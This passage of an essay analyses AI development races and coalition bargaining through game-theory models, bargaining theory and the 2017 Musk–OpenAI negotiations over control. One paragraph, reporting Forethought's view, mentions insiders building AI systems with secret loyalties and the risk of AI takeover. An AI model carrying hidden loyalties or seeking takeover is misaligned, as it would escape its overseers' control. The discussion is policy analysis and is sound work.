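The danger from an excluded actor also depends on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount called its enmity, which is always less than 1.

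Their main result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that one attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race. If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of deploying cautiously, both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat higher, the trailing state waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Above a further threshold, the trailing state deploys its most powerful version immediately, because it can't expect to win any other way. The race then becomes less dangerous if that state catches up. The exact result holds only for certain risks and rates of progress, but the same pattern appeared in most of their numerical tests.

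Denying resources to a hostile and capable rival could therefore backfire. Cutting its chip supply by a fifth might leave it desperate but still able to gamble, whereas cutting it by nine-tenths might persuade it to give up. Stafford and colleagues mention helping the laggard catch up and helping the leader get further ahead as possible answers, but caution against applying the result too generally. They suggest that reducing enmity, for example through institutions that build trust, may work better than changing the gap between the rivals.

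Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they either wait or use the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Where enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case safety research is more likely to help. A coalition offering safety research as a concession should ask what the actor would start doing once it had the results.

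These conclusions describe the least dangerous way each race could go, so real races could be more dangerous. The model also treats the pace of research as fixed and leaves out agreements that one side enforces by threatening to resume racing if the other cheats.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds such an agreement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have given up nuclear weapons use nuclear technology peacefully. In the model, a leader and a laggard can both do research. Each discovery is useful, but research can cause accidents that hurt both sides. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI" and give its owner a lasting advantage. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap stays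 the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to competing.

Both the leader and the laggard have to prefer the deal to a race. In one numerical example, research costs 1 per period, transformative AI brings its owner 1 per period, and losing the race costs the other side 4 per period. The leader prefers the deal if it is no more than two discoveries ahead, because a more distant laggard is too weak to be worth paying. The laggard prefers the deal if it is at least two discoveries behind, because a closer laggard has too good a chance of winning. The deal therefore works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. If losing costs only 1 per period, the deal doesn't work at any gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

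Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when small advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. When small advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may accept a deal or give up without one. A coalition with a long lead over such a laggard has little reason to offer it anything to stop.

In some cases, the leader can get a laggard to stop racing only by offering know-how, even though cash might seem safer. If the laggard takes money and stops its research, it falls further behind every year. Eventually it is too weak to resume the race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing before it happens, so the leader will not offer the money in the first place. This problem arises when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. In other cases,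 cash and know-how both work, or only cash does.

Such a deal is attractive if it holds. The actor gets older technology but no say over the rules, so the risk with it inside need not be much higher than the coalition's risk alone. In the model, the deal can survive even when the leader cannot detect secret research, if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. But the deal works by keeping the actor able to race, so the coalition would be maintaining a potential rival indefinitely. The deal could also fail if a third developer appeared, a case the two-player model does not cover.

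### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that competitors may race towards a catastrophe even when they fully understand the danger. Suppose two companies could deploy an AI system worth $15 billion to whichever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs $9 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each company loses $100 billion.

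The company that deploys pays $9 billion for a 90% chance of gaining $15 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, so it can expect to lose $5.5 billion. If it waits and the other deploys, it can expect to lose $10 billion, so it is better off deploying, although both would be better off if neither did. If the damage were $1,000 billion, the company could expect to lose $95.5 billion by deploying and $100 billion by waiting, and the difference would still be $4.5 billion. The damage doesn't change the difference because a company suffers it no matter which of them deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which competitors deploy at an expected loss, and finds that it widens as the damage grows.

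However, the damage cancels out only if the other company is certain to deploy. If the chance is 40%, waiting costs $4 billion on average, less than the $5.5 billion loss from deploying. Tan accepts that restraint may be possible before a race starts, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable.

Actors also hold back in some other models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms pause when their capabilities are only a little beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares racing with an agreement that both states keep. A state stays in the agreement if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the value of winning divided by the value of the agreement, the chance that the race avoids catastrophe,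 and the state's chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains from breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is at least about 74%. Greater danger does deter racing in this model, because the state can choose the agreement instead.

Tan suggests making deployers liable for damage, or sharing the prize. In the example with $100 billion of damage, promising the loser about 35% of the system's value would eliminate the suicide region. A prospective rival might accept such a share instead of looser safety rules.

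### Charging for cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary remedy. An independent organisation would match AI companies that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research. Such cooperation speeds up development and so leaves less time for safety work. The organisation would therefore charge a Pigouvian fee, meaning one equal to the harm an activity does to others, and spend the money on making AI safe. The fee for each deal is

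λ · exp(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*g*

where λ is the speed at which safety research makes progress, τ is the time left before deployment and *D* is the damage from a catastrophe. Cooperation multiplies the value of the two projects by *k*, and that value grows at a rate *g* without it. The first part of the formula is the safety lost per year of lost time, and the last part is the amount of time lost.

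For example, let λ be 0.5 per year, with two years left before deployment. Cooperation makes the projects 5% more valuable, and their value is growing at 100% a year. The time lost is then a tenth of a year, which lowers the chance of a safe deployment by about 1.8 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee is about $18 billion. The companies will pay only if 5% of their combined value exceeds the fee, so together they must be worth more than about $370 billion, or ten times that if a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee for large companies. But because the fee rises with the potential damage while the gains stay the same, companies may refuse to pay when the danger is greatest.

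Kapelko proves that, under certain assumptions, the safety research would eventually close Tan's suicide region. One is that the loser of the race gets some share of the prize. If it gets nothing, which is close to what Tan expects for very advanced AI, the region never closes while any risk remains. The proof also requires that little of the money end up improving capabilities. If more than a critical share does, arranging more deals does not help, and in a stricter version of the calculation even a small share makes a very large programme counterproductive. Government projects could ignore the organisation, though Kapelko thinks the United States and China would be unlikely to cooperate with each other in any case.

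Even without such an organisation, the fee illustrates a danger that a coalition could overlook. If a new member brings chips and staff that let everyone work faster, the risk with the actor inside rises even if the safety rules don't change.

### Dangers other than accidents

The race models mostly cover accidents, but a coalition may also worry that a joint project would give a few people too much power. Suppose it thinks that admitting the actor would add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent seizure of power, and considers such a seizure as bad as an accident. The risk with the actor inside is then 12% instead of 9%, and the threshold in the original example rises from 28% to 50%. The coalition also has to adjust the risk with the actor outside in the same way, since the owner of a successful rival project might seize power too.

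A merger can also remove people who would have caught mistakes. If one evaluation team misses a dangerous model one time in five, two independent teams will both miss it only one time in 25. Combining them into a single team loses that protection, unless both teams already used the same tests and had the same blind spots.

Giving a careless new member access to technology creates a further risk, because the member could remove the leader's safeguards or connect a model to systems it was never tested with. Stafford and Trager leave out such accidents by assuming that shared technology causes none, since the leader has already tested it. The member could also leak what it learns. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

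Forethought weighs these wider dangers in its note on merging Western AI projects. It says a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. Security might also improve, because a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. The United States might extend its lead over China by pooling its computing power. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it would have more reason to steal the American models. The political argument for beating China could also make it harder for the United States to pause.

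Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would face no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it would probably work more closely with the government. Insiders could more easily build AI systems with secret loyalties, and they could more easily keep the best systems for themselves because no competitor would be selling something similar. Forethought fears that this could end in a coup. A single project could have formal checks on its power, but the people in charge could abandon them more easily than companies can ignore their competitors.

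Forethought's conclusion against a merger is only a best guess, though it says no one should be very confident that a merger would be good. It says the conclusion could be wrong if governments cannot regulate competing companies well or keep several projects secure, or if China would not speed up much in response. The conclusion also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might reasonably prefer a merger.

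The paper predicts a larger difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between one project and several. A single project might only train and safety-test models, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Separate projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A prospective rival could take part in either arrangement without gaining control of the whole project.

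## Working out what it costs to keep the actor in

Comparing the dangers shows the most the coalition should concede, but the coalition will usually hope to concede less. How much less depends on what each side would get by holding out. Bargaining theory gives fairly definite answers for two parties and much vaguer ones for three or more.

Suppose an agreement between the coalition and the actor would create gains worth 100, such as the profits of a joint project, for them to divide. At first, neither side gets anything until they agree, and neither has an alternative to the agreement.

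### How two parties divide a gain

Economists once thought the result would depend on a vague quality called bargaining ability. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash assumed instead that both sides were fully rational and equally skilled, and looked for a rule that would predict the deal from what each of them wanted. His rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division that maximises

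(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *c*)

where *x* and *y* are the shares of the actor and the coalition, and *a* and *c* are their disagreement payoffs. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, an equal split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a split of 60 to 40 gives only 2,400. If the actor's disagreement payoff is 30, the best division is 65 to 35, which leaves each side 35 better off than it would be without a deal. When both sides care only about the size of their share, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left.

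Attitudes to risk can change the split. Suppose the coalition's utility is the square root of its share, so that it values a certain 25 as much as a coin toss between nothing and 100. If the actor is indifferent to risk, it gets about 67 of the 100 even with both disagreement payoffs at zero, because the side that fears a breakdown more gets less.

Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar answer in 1982 by modelling the haggling. The two sides take turns to make offers, and each refusal causes a delay. Suppose that both value a share received one round later at 90% of its value today. The proposer has to offer only as much as the other side could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If the proposer keeps *x*, the other side gets 100 − *x* and accepts if this is at least 0.9*x*, the value today of keeping *x* in the next round. The proposer therefore keeps 100/1.9, or about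 52.6, and they agree at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares approach 50 each, as in Nash's solution.

The more patient side gets a larger share of the gains from a deal. If the coalition discounts the future at 30% a year and the actor at 10%, and the two sides exchange offers quickly, the actor gets 75% of the gains being divided. A coalition that wants rules in place before the next generation of models arrives may be in this weak position. It can strengthen its position by preparing to go without a deal for a while. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government, which had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before the government faced the miners' union.

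### What changes if the actor can leave

Now suppose the actor can leave for good and earn 30 from its own project. It still gets 50 from the coalition, because a threat to leave for less is not believable. If the project would earn 60, the threat is believable and the coalition has to offer 60, but no more. According to the *outside option principle*, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the actor would get anyway. In Muthoo's example, an employee on £65,001 a year asks for a rise because another firm has offered £65,000, which gives the employer no reason to agree. Voeten's condition for a believable threat to act alone follows the same logic.

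If the actor can earn the same sums while talks continue, those sums are disagreement payoffs. With a disagreement payoff of 0 for the coalition, Nash's solution then gives the actor 65 instead of 50, or 80 instead of 60. A coalition that used the wrong calculation could overpay by 15 or 20, or make an offer so low that the actor kept refusing it.

The outside option principle fits an actor that must stop talking before it builds. Examples are researchers who would have to resign from a laboratory to found their own, and a backer who would have to sell its stake first. The disagreement payoff is the better guide for an established developer, which can go on training and selling models during talks. Some actors have both income during talks and an offer from elsewhere. A company that earns 30 while talks continue gets 65, so an offer of 60 from another partner makes no difference. The coalition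 would have to match an offer of 70, and the company's earnings during talks would then no longer affect its share. If the coalition could also get 40 by leaving, no deal would be possible, because the two sides would need 110 and have only 100 to divide.

The distinction is less sharp when talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a court ruling or an election. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show how to include this risk. Suppose the actor can build only after talks end, and would then earn 30 while the coalition got nothing. If the yearly rate at which talks collapse equals both sides' yearly discount rate, the project counts as a disagreement payoff of 15, and the actor gets 57.5. If the collapse rate is much higher than the discount rate, the actor gets close to 65. An actor with a decent project of its own therefore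 benefits when talks are fragile, even if it would never choose to walk out.

The actor's future options matter too. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) surveys models in which the value of leaving changes over time, including one where an option affects the deal if it is good enough in just one later period. Suppose the actor's project is worth 30 now but will be worth 70 in a year, once its chips arrive, and both sides discount a year's delay by 10%. Waiting would give the actor 63 in today's terms and the coalition 27. Settling now saves 10, which they split equally, so the actor gets 68. A coalition that looked only at today's project would have expected to give the actor 50.

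Cunyat also describes a model by Compte and Jehiel in which every offer raises the other side's outside option. The parties may then start with offers they do not mean seriously, because a generous offer would give the other side a reason to leave. An AI coalition could create this problem for itself by sharing research during the talks as a sign of good faith, since the actor could take the research and build a better project alone. The coalition should probably describe the research during the talks and hand it over only after the agreement is signed.

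### Laboratory evidence

*An Outside Option Experiment*, a 1989 laboratory test by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, favoured the outside option principle. Its results suggest that, in the example above, an actor with an outside option of 30 would end up nearer 50 than 65.

Other experiments give reasons for caution. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, review a 1994 experiment by Weg and Zwick in which pairs bargained over $20. Each round of talks cost one player $2 and the other only 10 cents, so in theory the player with the lower cost, who was in the stronger position, should get almost everything. In some games, either player could also quit and receive nothing. This option should make no difference, since quitting is worse than almost any deal, and players with the higher cost quit in only four of 108 games. But having the option available led the stronger players to demand less. By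 their third game, a quarter of those who made the first offer demanded at least $18 when nobody could quit, while the top quarter demanded at least $14 when quitting was possible. The stronger player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of these games without the quit option and in none with it.

People may therefore respond to the threat of a walkout even when walking out would make no financial sense, perhaps because they expect an insulted partner to do it anyway. Patience also had less effect than theory predicted in a 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues. The theory gave the first player 91% of the money when that player was the more patient and 18% when the other was, but a prediction of equal payoffs fitted the results much better. Companies with professional negotiators and billions at stake may follow the theory more closely than students do. Even so, a coalition that expects an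 actor to accept 50 because its project is worth only 30 should allow for the chance that the actor will refuse out of pride.

### Why the principle can fail in theory

The outside option principle depends on when the parties can leave. In the version described so far, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. Cunyat explains that if a party can also leave as soon as the other side refuses *its* offer, each offer can be an ultimatum. The party making the offer may be willing to leave even with no alternative, because if it stays, the other side makes the next offer, which could also be an ultimatum. In *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998) prove that if both sides can leave in this way and get nothing by leaving, a range of deals becomes possible, some of them after long delays.

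A coalition could ask everyone to agree at the start to give a month's notice before leaving and to listen to a final offer during that month. This would bring the talks closer to the version in which a weak outside option has no effect. An actor that refused such a harmless-looking rule might be planning to use ultimatums.

Bargaining parties can also delay a deal when opportunities to leave come and go at random. In *Randomly available outside options in bargaining* (Ponsati and Sákovics, 2001), they sometimes do so because they hope a valuable opportunity will turn up. An actor courting a wealthy investor might stall for this reason without making any threat.

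The principle is also less reliable when the actor's outside option is a deal it still has to negotiate. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who approaches one of two buyers in each round. Suppose the seller is a research team whose work is worth 100 to the coalition and 60 to a competing laboratory. If everyone ignores earlier rounds, the team joins the coalition for about 60, as the principle predicts. But if behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, any price from 50 to 100 is possible.

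The price can fall to 50 if everyone expects the team to return to the same buyer whenever talks with that buyer fail. The buyers then hardly compete, because neither risks losing the team by refusing an offer. The price can rise towards 100 if the coalition expects that refusing an offer would send the team into long, fruitless talks with the laboratory. The coalition would pay a lot to avoid that delay, and the team would be willing to waste the time if returning early would get it a worse deal.

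Abreu and Manea show that two conditions together restore the principle. A failed round of talks with one buyer must not make a deal with that buyer dramatically more likely relative to a deal with the other, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that talks will fail. A coalition could look for signs that either condition is being broken. For example, if the actor keeps meeting another partner but never discusses a price, it may be holding those meetings to use up time. The result also weakens if chance decides whom the team meets. The price then cannot fall below 55, although it can still approach 100.

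Given these models, 50 and 60 are good estimates for an actor that has to leave before it builds, but only as a first approximation. The models also assume that the parties can divide the gains finely. Binmore and colleagues note that if a dollar can be split only into whole cents and the parties hardly mind a delay, any division can be an equilibrium. A coalition that can offer only one board seat or none may face a similar problem. Adding some money to the offer would help.

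### Paying to avoid harm

So far the coalition has lost nothing from the dispute except the gains from a deal. Now suppose the actor runs untested models while talks continue, and the coalition loses 20 as a result. The disagreement payoffs are then 30 for the actor and −20 for the coalition. A deal is worth 90 more to them together than continued disagreement, and each gets half of that on top of its disagreement payoff. The actor's share rises from 65 to 75, and the coalition is left with 25.

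| Value of the actor's project | Must stop talking to build | Builds during talks | Builds during talks and costs the coalition 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The harm doesn't increase what the actor can demand for staying if it would occur only after the actor left and leaving would not be worthwhile for the actor. Muthoo illustrates this with a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million dollars. The policeman would get nothing by reporting the crime, so the bribe is half a million however long the prison sentence would be. Similarly, an actor whose project is worth 30 cannot demand more because of the damage the project would do, provided the coalition is sure the actor would not leave, but few coalitions could be that sure when the damage would be catastrophic.

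When the actor builds during talks, each unit of harm to the coalition adds half a unit to the actor's share. The coalition can therefore reduce that share by protecting itself. If better computer security cut the harm from 20 to 10, the actor would get 70 instead of 75, and the coalition would be safer if the talks failed. But the actor gains from making the dispute worse whenever this hurts the coalition more than it hurts the actor. Suppose it could do another 10 of damage while losing 4 itself, perhaps by releasing a model before it was ready. Its share would rise from 75 to 78.

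Nash analysed this problem in 1953 by letting each side choose a threat before bargaining began. His result requires both sides to be bound by their threats, and Binmore and colleagues stress how hard such commitments are to make in practice. Without them, the outcome is again hard to predict. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* discusses wage talks in which a union that refuses an offer can choose whether to strike or keep working during the talks. Such talks have several possible outcomes, including some where the union strikes before reaching a deal it could have had at the start. An AI developer similarly chooses how fast to build while it negotiates. The coalition could first offer the actor a modest payment just to hold back its riskiest releases until the talks end.

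### Collecting from everyone who is afraid

An actor that threatens several parties can get an even better deal. Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind when they modelled a seller who profits from keeping a dangerous object off the market. Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union, and one estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared that they would spread. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and President Clinton promised another $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debt. Keeping the arsenal would have been a poor outside option, so much of Ukraine's bargaining power may have come from other countries' fears.

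Suppose a start-up has trained a powerful model and could sell it to one of three competing companies. The model would be worth 10 to the buyer and would cost each of the other two 8. The start-up could charge up to 18, since the buyer would gain 10 and avoid the loss of 8 it would suffer if a competitor bought the model. But the start-up can earn more by not selling. It announces that it will keep the model off the market if all three companies pay just under 8, and that if one refuses, it will sell to one of that company's competitors. Each company would rather pay than lose 8, so the start-up collects almost 24.

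The companies would be better off if they all refused, because the start-up would then keep its model and collect nothing. But under the selling procedure that Jehiel and colleagues design, any company that stopped refusing could buy the model for slightly less than 10, so the refusal would not last. The companies can support a joint refusal by compensating one another, although a seller that expects this may find terms that persuade one of them to buy anyway. A coalition facing such an actor should at least negotiate as a single body and tell its members what each has been offered.

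The seller in this model also has to know how much each company values the object. Otherwise, a seller who means only to collect payments may end up selling, even though the total harm is greater than the benefit to the buyer. Those who paid Ukraine to give up its weapons had some assurance because Ukraine was destroying them. A start-up could delete its model, but its staff would still know how to train another, so the coalition would get less assurance for its money.

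### Dividing the gains among three or more

A coalition usually has several members, each of which could leave or make a separate deal with the prospective rival. Rubinstein's method gives no single answer in that case. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties take turns proposing a division that all three must accept. If a share is worth at least half as much when received one round later, any division can be an equilibrium.

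Another approach is to look for divisions that no group of parties could improve on for all its members by breaking away. The set of these divisions is called the *core*. The earlier example with the research team has a core, in which the team joins the coalition and receives between 60 and 100. If the team received less than 60, it and the competing laboratory could both do better together.

Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that no division is stable. Suppose any two of three companies could run a joint project worth 100, the third would add no value, and a company alone would get nothing. If the three share equally, each gets about 33, and two of them can leave and take 50 each. The one left out can then offer one of the two 60 and keep 40. This can go on indefinitely. A stable division would have to give each of the three possible pairs at least 100, or 300 in total. That total counts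 each company twice, so the three would need 150 between them, but they have only 100.

The companies could solve this by making full membership more valuable. If the project were worth 160 with all three, equal shares of about 53 would be stable. Fear of the excluded company can also hold a group together. Suppose it would build a rival project that earned it 20 and reduced the other two's combined earnings by 40. A breakaway pair would then have only 60 to share, or 30 each, while an equal three-way split of the original 100 would give each about 33. This depends on what the third company would do once excluded, so whether its rival project is real also affects relations among the members.

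Even a stable coalition has to decide who pays the prospective rival. A payment that stops a dangerous project protects every member, including those who contribute nothing. Suppose four members would each lose 20 from the project, and the actor will drop it for 15. Any one of them would gain by paying the whole sum, but would gain more if another member paid. If they decide separately and all reason the same way, each pays with a probability of only about 9%, and there is a 68% chance that nobody pays. With two members instead of four, the chance that nobody pays is 56%. When the members can wait, each has a reason to let the harm continue longer in case another member pays first.

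An agreement to share the cost can fail because a member may refuse to pay if it expects the others to cover its share. If the price is 30, the four members could pay 7.5 each. But a member that refuses can predict that the other three will pay 10 each rather than lose 20 each, so it gets the protection free. At a price of 70, the four could still pay 17.5 each, but three would have to pay more than 23 each, which is more than they stand to lose. The project would then fail if any member refused, and that member would bear its own share of the loss.

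An actor can overcome the members' reluctance to pay by threatening them one at a time, as the start-up does when it offers to sell to a competitor of any company that refuses. The coalition can address the reluctance itself by collecting the money before it has anyone to pay, for example through a membership fee that goes into a common fund. No member can then save money by waiting for the others to pay. However, prospective rivals will know the fund exists, and some may make demands because of it.

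## Deciding how much control to hand over

Some prospective rivals want to be in charge, and money alone will not keep them in the coalition. Control is riskier to concede than money because whoever holds it can later rewrite every other term. If a company takes $1 billion in return for accepting eight-week tests, the coalition loses the money but keeps the tests. If the company instead gets a majority on the body that sets the tests, it can shorten them the next year, choose who joins that body, and vote to pay itself the $1 billion.

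### Why a promise to give control back is weak

An actor that asks for control often says it needs it only at the start. Suppose a wealthy backer offers to fund a new laboratory if he can run it for three years, after which he will hand it to an independent board. He may mean it, but the promise gets weaker in four steps:

1. The founders give him control at once, because they cannot compete without his money.
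2. Over three years the laboratory struggles or prospers, and the better it does, the more control of it is worth.
3. When the date arrives, he compares the value of staying in charge with the price of breaking his word.
4. By then, many of the people who could make him pay that price are his appointees or his employees.

Suppose a powerful actor has promised not to take control of a laboratory. Control would be worth 5 to him if the laboratory struggled, 20 if it did fairly well and 200 if it led the world. If he broke the promise, he would lose 50 through lawsuits, resignations and a damaged reputation. He would therefore break it only if the laboratory led the world. If the chance of that is 10%, founders who trust him will probably be right, but he would betray them in the case where it matters most who is in charge. This is true even if he was sincere when he signed, because whether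 he keeps the promise depends on what he stands to gain later. A penalty above 200 would deter him, but few people could credibly promise one, and the laboratory that would have to sue him would be under his control.

A coalition cannot hand over a majority of votes in instalments, as it can with money, because the actor can use the first year's majority to decide what happens in the second year.

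### What Musk asked for in 2017

OpenAI's founders faced this problem two years after they started the laboratory as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk as its main donor. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post written while Musk was suing the company. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the laboratory needed to increase its graphics chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level, might eventually cost up to $10 billion. Musk and the other founders came to agree that they needed a for-profit company to raise that much money, though they later disagreed about how large its role was meant to be.

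The founders could not agree on who would control the company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on LessWrong drawn largely from court exhibits, includes a memo of 28 August from Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others. She thought Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would let Musk have near-full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

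The talks went on regardless. Musk first asked for 90% of the equity, according to Sam Altman's testimony, reported in CTV News' *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*. By early September he wanted between 50% and 60%. On 13 September he proposed that an investor group he dominated should appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three seats between them. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", he wrote. He hoped for a board of 12, or more probably 16, on which his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he would be comfortable with.

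Under the rule in the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's appointees, with four of the seven seats, could therefore have blocked any appointment that would have diluted his majority. Any two of the other directors could also have blocked appointments, but they would not have started with a majority. Musk predicted that control would change quickly, but the voting rule would have let him prevent that.

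Directors who hold a quarter of the seats and vote together can decide much more than a quarter of the votes. Suppose four directors on a board of 16 always vote together and the other 12 decide independently, each as likely to vote yes as no. The four then determine the result 73% of the time. On a board of 12, they determine it 82% of the time. These figures are too high for most boards, because real directors talk to one another and often agree. Musk wrote that in his experience a single vote hardly ever decided anything.

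At the 2026 trial, Musk said he had expected his share to fall below half "probably within a few years" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). He pointed to Tesla, his car company, where he once had a majority stake and now has around 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). The comparison gives him some support, because he did let other shareholders in. But he remained Tesla's chief executive throughout the later part of that decline, and in January 2024 he openly threatened to build elsewhere if he didn't get part of his share back, saying he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes.

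### The objection and the end of the talks

On 20 September 2017, when they were close to a final commitment, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but his conduct in the talks suggested otherwise. For example, he said he hated being chief executive but insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had apparently argued that the founders' ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual in it once it was on track to build AGI.

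The two also blamed themselves. They wrote that they had not pressed the question of control because they had been thinking about their financial return and their equity seemed good enough. A coalition whose members each expect a large payment from a deal should watch for this danger, since an actor that wants control may be able to get it by offering generous shares. The email also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and whether AGI was really his main motive.

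Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later. What he threatened over the following months was narrower than later retellings suggest.

| Date | What Musk said he would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2017 | Stop funding OpenAI | Unless the founders firmly committed to stay |
| 31 January 2018 | Reduce his involvement to near zero and distance himself publicly | Unless OpenAI fixed its problems |
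| 20 February 2018 | Pursue advanced AI at Tesla | None, because he was already leaving |

Within an hour of his first reply on 20 September, Musk added that he was not giving OpenAI an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which he had withdrawn. The published emails contain no demand for control backed by a threat to build a rival. His leverage at that point came from withholding money, which left OpenAI worse off if they failed to reach a deal.

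The fear of a rival was still real. In his private notes of 6 November, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman returns several times to what would happen if Musk started a competitor inside Tesla. OpenAI maintains that Musk seemed intent on doing so whatever the founders decided. If that is right, the prospect of a rival was a warning in Elhauge's sense, and the founders would have been conceding control to prevent something Musk wanted to do anyway.

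Musk also had a commitment problem, because he worried that he was paying for a laboratory whose staff would leave to found a start-up. In October, by OpenAI's account, he asked for two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit one another's staff. Sutskever and Brockman did not accept, partly because he would have remained free to start a competitor while they were committed to staying.

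Musk then proposed bringing OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the proposal included an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would rise quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote on 31 January 2018 that Tesla could be OpenAI's "cash cow", and Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman with his agreement. The founders had already objected that Tesla's first duty was to its shareholders. Musk left OpenAI's board in February. That December, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change. He founded xAI on 9 March 2023.

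### What the 2026 trial settled

OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website, and it wanted to win the lawsuit Musk had brought. Musk argued that he had given about $38 million to a charity, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for their own benefit. He acknowledged that he had wanted initial control of a for-profit arm, but said the arm was meant to be a small addition to the nonprofit. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he describes the September email as the founders going back on what they had agreed. He thought they really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

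Some of the evidence helped Musk. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In November he wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they changed it three months later. OpenAI replies that he wrote this while deciding not to make such a promise. By the time of the trial Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so both his worry about one man's control and his own financial interest had given him reason to get away from Musk.

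Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also testified that when the others asked who would take over if Musk died, Musk said he had not thought about it much, but perhaps control should pass to his children. Even if Musk sincerely promised to give up control, that promise would not cover an heir.

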